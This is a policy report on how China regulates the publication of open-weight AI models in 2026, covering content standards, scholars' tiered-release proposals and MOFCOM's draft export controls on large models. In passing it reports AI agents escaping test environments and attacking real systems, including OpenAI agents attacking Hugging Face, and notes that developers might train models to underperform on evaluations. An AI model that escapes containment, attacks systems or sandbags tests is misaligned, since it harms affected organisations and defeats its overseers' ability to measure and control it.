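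Webster also suggests that officials may see other ways to reduce the risks, particularly for biological and chemical weapons. Chinese rules on generative AI cover training data and later stages of development, so a regulator could require changes to either instead of banning open release. Filtering the training data would reduce these risks more than adding refusals, because users can remove refusals.

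His last hypothesis is that China gains time by following the United States. If the best Chinese open models are about six months behind, American companies should encounter any new danger first, and Beijing can then block the next release or require a specific remedy. This would work fairly well for a danger inherent in capable models, such as an agent that escapes its test environment. News broke in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Moonshot didn't upload Kimi K3's weights until the 27th, so officials had at least a few days to intervene, but they evidently let the release go ahead.

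America's lead would give much less warning of dangers that come from publishing a model. American companies keep their best models closed, so the first model of a given ability to have its safeguards stripped may well be Chinese. By the time a warning comes from America, Chinese developers may already have published a model with part of the same ability, and nobody can withdraw a model once it is published.

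Webster is a little skeptical of the question of why Beijing hasn't banned open weights, because people who ask it assume that Beijing should have wanted to. He compares this with the years American scholars spent asking when China would become a democracy. Officials may also not have made up their minds. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin in July that nobody in government was pressing them to close their weights. That same month, Reuters reported on talks between MOFCOM and developers about limits on the most advanced models. Graylin considers three explanations: the laboratories did not know, officials disagreed with one another, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights.

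### "Open source and openness" as a slogan

The phrase "open source" has always covered much more than model weights, so the wording of Xi's line about it does not support the many foreign readers who took it as a promise that Chinese companies would go on publishing their best models. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who wrote part of Graylin and colleagues' report, thinks that Xi did commit China to openness for the long term. But by openness she means sharing know-how, infrastructure and resources in general, and she calls the question of open-weight releases "almost beside the point".

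The sceptical reading can go too far. The AI Plus opinions say that models should be open, and Xi spoke the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, when his audience would have had open weights in mind. His words gave companies good reason to believe that the state still welcomed open releases. Schaefer seems about right that China isn't ready to abandon open source "just yet", though she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

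China could keep all of Xi's specific promises to other countries without publishing another frontier model. Those promises were 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

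## Domestic rules and the proposals for tiered release

Under Xi's promises, domestic law and regulators decide which models Chinese companies may publish. At the end of 2026, that law covers AI services in some detail but barely covers the publication of weights. Chinese legal scholars have proposed several ways to fill the gap, from lighter liability for open-source developers to a ban on publishing the most dangerous models.

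### What the 2023 rules cover

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

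In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024), Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes the Measures as the world's first departmental rule for generative AI as a whole. He also mentions that providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, a duty that matters for open models. A company that downloads Qwen and follows Alibaba's licence has a lawful source in the ordinary sense.

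A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file with the CAC. In practice this includes nearly every public chatbot. To file, the company has to submit its own assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials can ask for changes before they accept the filing, so the process works much like licensing.

The technical detail is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but it is meant to support the filing system, so a company that ignores it may not get its filing approved. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the English translation, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter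 provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

The standard sets three main thresholds:

- Providers must sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
- At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks, in a test with at least 1,000 questions.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

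The 90% test applies to what the model itself produces, before any further processing, so a company can't pass by relying on a filter to make up for a bad model. This makes the test useful for open weights, because a downloaded copy has no filter either, and the result remains valid for that copy until somebody retrains it. The standard doesn't require testing a copy with the refusals removed.

The list of risks overlaps little with the dangers that TC260's frameworks associate with open models. It covers subversion, separatism, obscenity, eight named kinds of discrimination, commercial violations such as the disclosure of trade secrets, and harm to other people's reputation or privacy. Weapons and hacking have no separate entry. They could come under "endangering national security" or under other content that the law prohibits, but the company that writes the questions can decide how many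 concern nerve agents. If 20 questions in a test of 1,000 do, a model that answers all 20 in full loses two percentage points and can still pass comfortably.

One passage, evidently written with phones and cars in mind, covers models that run on the user's own device. The provider has to activate the service through official channels, build in a module that checks the output against a keyword library, and send out security patches when the device connects to the internet. A phone manufacturer can meet these requirements, but a developer that only uploads a file to Hugging Face can't meet any of them.

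### The rule on filed base models

GB/T 45654-2025 replaced SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from February 2024. That document required anyone building a service on another company's foundation model to use a model that its developer had already filed with the regulator. A Chinese start-up could download Meta's Llama but could not offer it to the Chinese public under this rule, because Meta had not filed it.

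The requirements in the 2025 standard contain no such rule. Under the standard, providers "should" disclose which foundation model they use, a weaker term than the "shall" used in most of the surrounding provisions.

The rule is no longer an explicit requirement, but it may persist in practice. An official reviewing a filing can still ask where the base model came from and decide that an unfiled foreign model has no lawful source. However, a company facing this objection can now point out that the current standard does not support it.

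There is a reasonable case for dropping the rule. The company that offers the service has to pass the content tests with the model it actually uses, so a separate filing for the base model adds little. But the old rule had one useful effect on open release, which is now lost. It gave developers that wanted Chinese companies to build on their models a reason to put those models through the filing process, even if they ran no chatbot of their own.

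### One model in three places

A hypothetical company in Hangzhou trains a large model and publishes the weights on Hugging Face, but doesn't run a chatbot or an API.

No domestic AI rule requires a company to get approval before uploading a model's weights. Offering weights for download does not count as providing a service to the public, because the standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, either for people or for other software. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) will still know most of the leading developers, because they also run chatbots in China and have filed them with the agency. It can use that relationship to ask for caution, but the filing covers only the chatbot.

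Some general rules apply to the Hangzhou company while it is still developing the model. People's Daily Online's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a trial guideline from ten government departments on the ethics review of AI technology. Reviewers look at how developers choose training data, whether the model's design is sound, and whether there are measures against bias and exploitation. They also consider whether the technology is controllable, which is probably the criterion under which they could most easily raise a question about published weights. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, also has new provisions on AI, but these are not a condition for release. People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* describes them as supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight.

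A second company, in Chengdu, then downloads the model and turns it into a homework helper for Chinese schoolchildren. This company is the provider, so it has all the duties that the developer avoided. It must file the service, run the content tests, check what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal material, and employ enough staff to monitor the service. Because the users are children, it must let parents limit the hours of use. It must also inspect the model regularly for backdoors, although it did not train the model.

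If the model fails the 90% test, the Chengdu company has to fix it with further training or choose another. The Measures give the company no claim against the developer in Hangzhou, whose only obligations to it are those in the licence. Whoever offers a model to the public is therefore legally responsible for defects in the base model, despite knowing the least about how they arose.

The duties shrink again if the Chengdu company installs the model only for its own accountants, because the accountants are not "the public" and the Measures don't apply. This exemption covers much of the private use that open weights make possible.

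In the last case, someone in Brazil downloads the same file and retrains it to write ransomware. No Chinese rule on generative AI applies to them. They may be breaking the licence and are probably breaking Brazilian law. If they attack a Chinese hospital, Chinese criminal law may also apply, but only after the attack and only if the police can find the attacker. If they offer the retrained model to users in China, the CAC can have the service blocked. The developer has no legal duty to look for such copies or warn anyone about them.

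Chinese courts can punish domestic misuse without a special rule on open models. People's Daily Online reported that a Shanghai court sentenced two people, one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months, for developing an AI app that produced obscene content for profit. It said both had appealed. Criminal law works less well against a fraudster using a private copy of a model than against people who sell a product openly.

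### The expert draft laws

A comprehensive AI law could cover publication directly. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, listed such a law among the year's priorities. On 31 July, just after Moonshot had uploaded Kimi K3, a spokesman for China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), promised to speed up work on the law. According to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), he counted the trillion-parameter models of DeepSeek and Moonshot among the achievements of the first half of the year.

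Scholars have meanwhile drafted AI laws of their own. The best known is the Model AI Law, from a group that Zhou Hui led at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It grew out of a research project at the academy, and its full title has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions". Cheung and Wang point out that neither the legislature nor the State Council asked for it. Foreign readers sometimes mistake it for a government bill because the academy is a state institution.

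Version 2.0, from 2024, would require foundation model developers to manage risks, models and data systematically and to set aside enough resources for safety. Zhou writes that they would also have to deal with violations in the ecosystem around their model. That duty suits a company that runs a platform much better than a developer of open weights.

The draft softens these duties for open source by reducing liability. Someone who publishes a component for AI development free of charge would not be liable if they clearly explained what it does and what its safety risks are. Someone who provides a whole AI system free and as open source could have their liability reduced or waived if they can prove they have a compliance system that meets national standards and have taken suitable safety measures.

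It is unclear whether Moonshot's models count as free under these conditions, because the company asks outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Existing national standards cover services, so a developer that only publishes weights would not know which to meet. It would have to wait for a standard on open release or persuade a court that its own precautions were good enough.

Liability also takes effect late, because a court would consider the developer's precautions only after someone had suffered harm and sued. By then, there would be thousands of copies of the model. The threat of a lawsuit might still encourage a rich company to test a model before releasing it. It would have much less effect on a small laboratory that could not pay the damages, or on a developer whose victims live abroad and are unlikely to sue in China. Full liability for every use would also make it unwise for a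 university to release even a useful model, since it can't foresee what every stranger will do with it.

A second group of scholars, associated with Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, wrote a rival unofficial text usually called the scholars' draft. According to Zhou, the Model AI Law focuses on what developers must do, while the scholars' draft focuses on who is legally responsible for a foundation model. Zhang has also influenced the existing rules, and is listed as a main drafter of GB/T 45654-2025 and of the document it replaced. In 2025 she published an article with He Jiaxin on legal safeguards for responsible innovation in open-source AI. Cheung and Wang count her among the prominent experts who favour tiered regulation.

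### Three tiers or a list of banned models

The proposals of 2026 are stricter and take effect earlier. In May the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open source, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Cheung and Wang summarise them as follows:

1. Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would file it with a regulator.
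2. Strategic and frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and would be subject to substantive export controls.
3. Developers would in principle not open core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only to a limited extent within a strictly controlled scope.

The venue gives the proposal prestige but little authority. The court hears disputes over patents and other technical intellectual property, so open-source licences are a natural subject for it. It does not decide which models companies may publish, and inviting Chen to speak did not mean that it adopted the scheme. Another speaker at the event, Gu Lingyun, praised open weights as sovereign infrastructure but also worried that nobody can recall a published model or track modified copies.

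In an article on the uncertain risks of open-source models, Huang Li proposes a negative list, under which developers could publish anything not on the list. They could not publish a model if people could use its weights to work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in systems. A major National Social Science Fund project supported the article.

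The weapons half of the list is close to what Xiao Qian and others want, and has the same difficulty with thresholds. The vulnerabilities half, read literally, would ban most of the best open models that China has published, because any model that is good at programming can find some vulnerabilities. A narrower reading, limited to models that can find and exploit serious flaws without expert help, would be much easier to defend, but it would need tests and a pass mark.

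Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who are enthusiastic about openness, also favour tiers in a June 2026 journal article on the move from open code to open weights. Zhang describes the export of open models as "using technology to carry rules", and considers it more persuasive than exporting the rules alone. For someone with this view, tiers keep most releases free by dealing separately with the few that might cause a scandal. Huang starts from the dangers, so a regulator following Huang could put a very different number of models in the top tier than one following Zhang and Xu.

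| | Who decides | By what test | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing filing system | CAC | Safety of the service's answers and data | Before a public service opens |
| Model AI Law 2.0 | Whoever rules on liability | Compliance system and safety measures | After harm |
| Chen's tiers | Not specified | How strategic or sensitive the technology is | Before release or export |
| Huang's negative list | The government, through the list | Usefulness for weapons or for finding vulnerabilities | Before release |

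Kimi K3 is a good test case because British and American testers found that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. Moonshot needed no permission to publish it under the present rules. The Model AI Law would also have allowed publication, but Moonshot might later have had to defend its precautions in court. Chen's scheme would have put Kimi K3 in at least the second tier, so Moonshot would have had to wait for an assessment before publishing it. Huang's list, read literally, would have barred Moonshot from ever releasing the weights.

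Chen and Huang have the advantage on timing, because a decision about open weights has to come before publication to have much effect. Their weakness is that the decision depends on which mistake the assessor would rather risk. Wrongly blocking a harmless model will bring complaints from its developer, its users and probably the local government, while wrongly passing a dangerous one may bring criticism in the press. The assessor's preference will depend on the agency, since the industry ministry would probably lean towards release and the security services against it. Chen's scheme, as Cheung and Wang report it, names no agency, which is a serious omission.

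Derivative models would make even the lightest tier a lot of work to administer. Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. If each required a filing that took an official one hour to process, the work would occupy 50 people for a year. A workable scheme would have to exempt most derivatives, but then someone could retrain a model that officials had judged harmless and publish a much more dangerous version. Many of the people who make derivatives live outside China and would not file anything.

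A test based on abilities gives developers the useful option of weakening a model so that they can publish it. Some have already done so. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from the training data is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though not perfect. A rule with clear thresholds would encourage more of this, but it would also encourage companies to aim just below the threshold or to train models to do badly on the test.

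### Is Beijing converging on tiers?

In an August 2026 article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Cheung and Wang begin by claiming that Beijing is "converging" on tiered governance. Companies would release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. They conclude more modestly that the tiered system "remains a conversation among legal scholars and in the Party's mouthpiece" and has not reached legislation, but appears to be gaining support.

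The conclusion fits their evidence better than the opening does. The support they describe comes from professors and from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. By late July, the account was explaining the idea to ordinary audiences. State media do not usually promote an idea that the leadership dislikes, so this is some evidence that leaders do not oppose it. But such an account can also test an idea that officials have not settled on.

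Agreement among legal scholars is even weaker evidence, because Chinese law often sorts things into grades. The Data Security Law already separates ordinary, important and core data, and Chen's three tiers closely resemble those categories. This makes it plausible that any future rule on open models will have tiers, but it gives little idea of what each tier would include. The policy would be different if the top tier held three hundred models rather than three.

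Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会* (2026) reports that a State Council meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang on 16 October 2026 called for measures graded and classified by industry, and for better risk assessment. Grading by industry resembles Framework 2.0's method and, like that method, would not settle whether a developer should publish a model.

The best official evidence for the claim was MOFCOM's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limits on the most advanced models. Officials raised the possibility of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. This will probably make companies think harder about what they publish, even if it never becomes law. But the suggestion concerns secrets, and a developer that publishes its own weights is not leaking them in the usual sense.

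On the same day as the State Council meeting, MOFCOM released a draft export catalogue that would ban some AI exports and license others. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that exports involving open-source technology could get automatic licences. This is a kind of tiering, and it made Cheung and Wang's forecast from two months earlier look more plausible. However, the catalogue applies to exports, and no Chinese agency has proposed a matching system for domestic release.

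In Cheung and Wang's summary, the most sensitive models are confined to domestic use, whereas Chen would mostly not open them at all. Open release within China alone is barely possible, because if thousands of Chinese companies could download a model, one careless or dishonest employee could put it on a foreign website. A model that Beijing wanted to keep within China would have to remain closed there too, or be available only to a few organisations that the government trusts.

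### The planning commission's statement of November 2026

Wang Ruomeng, deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, gave the fullest official account of the planned rules on 3 November. He told reporters that the NDRC is speeding up legislation to oversee AI throughout a model's life, and plans safety standards and ethical guidelines for every stage from development to operation. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. They would get transition periods and detailed guidance, and each sector would have a regulatory sandbox, where companies could try things out under relaxed rules. Officials would regularly review how the rules were working and revise any that were no longer suitable.

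Wang said that China would keep encouraging open AI development during the five-year plan that runs to 2030, and he did not mention tiers of release. On the same day, Li Qiang stressed China's commitment to open-source innovation at an internet conference in Wuzhen, according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). The two speeches suggest that the leadership had not decided to restrict publication at home.

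The present rules don't cover the imaginary company in Hangzhou because it offers no service, but the standards could change that. Rules that begin with development would apply to the company before it published anything, and a standard for that stage could require it to test the model for misuse, or to test a copy with the refusals removed. A duty to disclose vulnerabilities would also help with defect propagation, because companies that build on a model would hear about its flaws from the developer instead of discovering them one by one.

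According to IT Home's report of the press conference, Wang called for better technical means to trace AI misuse to its source and for firm action against crimes that use AI. Tracing will be harder for open models, because a criminal who runs one privately leaves no records with a provider and can switch off any label the software adds to its output.

Rule-making on agents has gone further than rule-making on open release. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* describes a May 2026 policy from the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry that requires developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by agents. The mandatory national standard for agents is also being drafted. In September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. These risks come from what a model does by itself, and officials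 seem readier to write binding rules about them than about what other people do with a model once its weights are released.

On 26 November the National Data Administration asked for comments on draft opinions about data for AI. One item, reproduced in IT Home's *国家数据局* (2026), would require AI companies, "as technology providers", to take reasonable and necessary steps against output that harms national security or other people's rights. They would also need an emergency procedure and a channel for complaints. A company that had taken such steps could use this to reduce or escape liability, while one that had not would be liable for the harm. In ordinary language, a publisher of weights is surely a technology provider, although the complaints channel suggests that the drafters were again thinking of services. The arrangement resembles the relief in the Model AI Law, but this one was proposed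 by a government agency, in a draft that is mostly about who may train on whose data.

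## The draft export controls on advanced models

Trade rules were the restrictions on AI models that came closest to becoming law in 2026. In early July, Reuters reported that MOFCOM had spent a month meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to their best models, including some unreleased ones. The News' *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* summarises the report, which relied on three anonymous sources. Two of them said the discussions covered closed models as well as more open ones. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

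Of the three companies, Z.AI had the most to lose from a limit on publication, because Alibaba and ByteDance already kept their top models closed. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Webster suggests that the talks could have been about weakening models before release or withholding the strongest versions. He advises readers to watch for a company closing its top model after years of publishing, and for open models showing evidence of government-required limits.

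Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said at the time that China would have to accept that "some models will eventually become dangerous". He thought the Chinese government was in the position the US government had been in a few months earlier, when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos because the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own.

### What MOFCOM proposed

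On 16 October, MOFCOM and the science ministry issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table groups the main ones, based on Akin's summary.

| Subject | Proposed ban | Proposed licence requirement |
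|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AI that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data" |
| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set thresholds |
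| Large models | None | Weights, source code and architecture of models that meet any of three tests |
| Synthetic media | Systems that verify authenticity to address risks from cross-border data transfers | Detection systems with at least 98% accuracy and recall |
| Hardware | None | Certain chip designs, and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

MOFCOM gave its reasons in a set of questions and answers, which IT Home reprinted. The ministry calls the revision routine and expects companies to remain free to export most AI technology. To decide whether a model is subject to the controls, officials would ask whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The answer depends on how foreign users get the model:

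| Route abroad for a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| The Chinese provider's own cloud abroad | Covered, with an automatic licence available |
| A foreign customer's computers | Covered, with no automatic licence mentioned |
| Open-source release | Covered, with an automatic licence available |
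| Technology already public | Outside the controls |

MOFCOM offers the exemption for hosted services to restricted models but not to banned ones, such as a model trained on core data.

If the Reuters account is right, the idea changed between July and the October draft. Limiting foreign access to closed models could have meant cutting off foreign API customers, but the October draft does not restrict them. MOFCOM says it heard from the main companies before publishing, and they would have had good reason to defend their sales to those customers.

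### The registration duty and the wait for a final catalogue

The bans and licence requirements were proposals, but a registration duty took effect on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and exports that had already begun must also be registered. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, authorises someone abroad to use technology held in China, or lets that technology come under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add cases by notice.

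ChinaTalk sees the ownership rule as a response to the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. A Chinese security review led the companies to reverse the deal. This is the first draft revision of the catalogue to come with an interim registration system, and ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants the registration data to help it decide what to license.

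Public comment closed on 15 November. Ding and Anderson still described the plan as a draft proposal on 17 November, as did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer on 3 December. MOFCOM does not appear to have issued a final catalogue by then, so companies had to register their exports but did not yet need the proposed licences.

Earlier revisions of the catalogue took between six months and a year. MOFCOM published one draft in late 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023. Han Kun's *因时而变* (2024), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, explains that the ministry narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on advanced technology after hearing from industry. The final catalogue had 134 entries, down from 164. MOFCOM released the next revision, on battery technology, for comment in January 2025 and finalized it on 15 July with Announcement 28.

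If the AI entries follow that pattern, they will become final between about April and October 2027, though two cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Both earlier revisions took effect on the day MOFCOM published them, so AI companies may get no transition period. That gives them a reason to adapt while the rules are still a draft.

### Three tests for a large model

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

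- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications).
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, important copies saved during training, the source code, the architecture, and methods for training and running the model efficiently.

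The first threshold also appears in a 2023 US executive order, California's AI safety law (SB 53), and an export rule that the US issued in January 2025 and later withdrew. MOFCOM says it consulted international practice, and one of its web servers hosts a Chinese translation of the January 2025 rule.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For every token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the program works out how to adjust the weights. One of Alibaba's models is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. As the name indicates, it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for any one token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, the estimate is:

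6 × (95 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

The training compute for Alibaba's model is about a fifth of the 10^26 limit. To reach the limit, Alibaba would have to train the model on about 175 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as it used. But the model meets the parameter test as soon as its designers choose its size, before training begins.

The two tests give such different results because this model uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, the same training would take about 5 × 10^26 operations, well over the limit. Developers short of chips like this design because it lets them train a large model with relatively little computing power. A compute test alone would therefore miss the strongest Chinese models. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research organisation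 Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 by 20 October. The largest training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25.

Four Chinese models had more than two trillion parameters by then: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen 3.8 models. More will follow, since the latest models from DeepSeek and Z.AI already have about a trillion or more, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion, according to The Straits Times. A developer could avoid the parameter test by stopping at 1.9 trillion, probably with little loss of ability.

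The top-ten test might still cover that model. Under the draft, officials could consider overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency and other measures. They could use rankings from mainstream testers and large industrial platforms, but MOFCOM doesn't specify which ones. A small model could need a licence because it was unusually cheap to train. Safety is an even odder criterion, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests could need a licence for ranking in the top ten for safety, while a more dangerous model that ranked twentieth on every measure would not.

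Timing is also a problem, because outsiders can't rank an open model before they have access to it. A developer that publishes the weights on the first day therefore has to guess how the model will rank, while one that offers it through an API first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, can look at early results before releasing the weights.

Press and legal accounts also disagree about how the tests relate to the entry on important data. The Straits Times describes a restriction on models that were trained on such data and also meet the size or ranking test. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data and large models as separate entries, so a model could need a licence for its size alone. Their reading is safer for developers to follow. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model can escape the important-data entry if, for example, the data was lawfully public, but this does not exempt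 it from the large-model entry.

### Is publishing weights an export?

MOFCOM's statement implies that open-sourcing AI technology can count as an export, because the ministry lists it among the exports that would qualify for an automatic licence. But MOFCOM excludes technology that has already become public through open-source release or academic papers.

These provisions are consistent if only a model's first publication counts as an export. Suppose Alibaba obtains an automatic licence and uploads a model. A German company can then download it, and an American cloud provider can offer it to customers, without any Chinese licence. The first upload is probably not exempt on the grounds that it makes the model public, because the automatic licence for open-source releases would then be unnecessary.

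The underlying law does not settle whether releasing a model's weights openly counts as exporting technology. A law firm's guide for Chinese technology companies, *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), quotes the regulations, which define a technology export as a transfer out of China through trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation. Posting weights online for free does not clearly fit this definition, but the regulations also list licensing and "other" transfers as methods of export, and most open releases come with a licence that lets people abroad use the model. The guide, which predates the draft, considered it uncertain how much sharing of an AI model would count as providing technology.

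Developers already face this question when they decide whether to register. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights as an example of authorising foreign use. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. A cautious developer would therefore register a 2.4-trillion-parameter model before uploading it. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the recipient, destination and expected value of the export among the required details. A free download has no fixed recipient or destination, and its price is zero.

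The ordinary licensing procedure would fit open releases even worse, because it assumes a contract and an open release has none. An exporter of restricted technology applies to the provincial commerce department and passes a technical review before signing a contract, then applies again after signing. MOFCOM says that with an automatic licence, exporters could basically proceed as soon as they file. Shivam reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found it unclear what this means in practice.

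If officials must grant the licence immediately, the requirement is little more than a duty to notify the ministry and could not stop a dangerous release. But if they can pause an application to ask questions, they can review models before publication. Chen Bing's tiers would make that power explicit, while the export rules could create it without stating it. Thorbecke similarly argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

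China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Read literally, the entry on personalised recommendations could cover software that many internet companies use, but few have had licence applications accepted for review, according to the law firm's guide. The entry hardly affects most companies, though Beijing could use it to block a sale it disliked. Officials could apply the entry on large models in the same way, allowing nearly every release and blocking the rare one that alarms them.

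The draft would also make it easier to publish a model than to give a private copy to one foreign customer. Suppose a Brazilian bank wants to run a closed Chinese model with 2.4 trillion parameters on its own computers. The developer would need an ordinary licence, even though it knows the bank and can hold it to a contract. If the developer published the weights instead, it could get an automatic licence, and anyone, including the bank, could download them. This makes sense as support for open source, but preventing misuse would call for stricter licensing of publication than of private copies.

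MOFCOM also promises easier exports for technology sharing among members of WAICO. If ordinary licences become hard to get, membership may become more valuable.

### Protecting technology and preventing misuse

MOFCOM's public case for the AI controls relies mostly on the risk of misuse. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's spokesperson warns that non-state actors could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems. The spokesperson's example is AI that generates and modifies malicious code. That risk is a good reason to control hacking tools, but it doesn't explain why a company should need a licence to export a chip design.

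According to ChinaTalk, the controls on large models, chip designs and computing clusters mainly protect intellectual property, while those on cyber capabilities, sensitive training data and minority languages mainly protect state security. It places content detectors and agents somewhere between the two. Xi might reject this division, since he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

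None of the tests for large models measures how much harm a model could do, which supports ChinaTalk's classification. A model with 2.5 trillion parameters would need a licence even if it had no ability to hack, while a model with a trillion parameters that could break into a hospital's network would need one only if it reached a top-ten list or came under one of the cyber entries.

Chinese commentary also tends to emphasise protecting valuable technologies. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* want to stop core technologies from leaving the country. A commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, presents the list as a way to protect national assets now that China has technologies other countries want. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that the choice of AI, solar power and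 biotechnology, where China has a growing advantage, made the additions "more than routine maintenance".

The draft rule protects intellectual property but exempts open source. Publishing a model's weights gives away only part of the developer's intellectual property. A competitor can run a downloaded model and study its structure without learning how the developer prepared the data or kept thousands of chips working together. Under the draft, a company could publish its weights with an automatic licence and still need an ordinary one to sell its training methods to a foreign rival.

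The strongest control on misuse is the proposed ban on offensive cyber technology. It would cover AI that writes malicious code, adapts to get past defences and keeps altering the code to escape detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and can attack the sensitive systems MOFCOM lists. AI that helps people find vulnerabilities would only require a licence, because defenders use it too.

The ban plainly covers a program built to produce malware that meets the thresholds. It is unclear whether it also covers general-purpose models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which can do some of the same work without being designed for it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may matter whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for a sensitive use, which would favour a narrow reading. On a broad reading, a developer could not publish such a model at all, because automatic licences are only for restricted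 technologies. A careful company might therefore weaken its model's hacking ability rather than wait for an answer.

Even a broad ban would have large gaps. The exemption for public technology also applies to the banned AI entries, so they would not cover hacking software whose code is already on the internet. The catalogue also controls only exports. An attacker in China who uses an AI tool against a foreign ministry has not exported it, so the ban would do little about a campaign like Vapor Panda's if the group operates from China. The ban also would not apply to someone abroad who retrains a published model for crime, the case Framework 2.0 warned about.

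None of the AI entries in Akin's summary mentions biological or chemical weapons. The biomedicine part of the draft would ban the export of certain methods for making pathogens more dangerous, but not the export of a model that explains them. Xiao Qian's proposed restrictions on models with CBRN abilities therefore have no direct counterpart in the draft.

### How developers responded

By mid-November, several leading developers had become more careful with their models. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot and Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4, respectively, and that recent Chinese models had become better at defence. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Z.AI had reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing the model in August.

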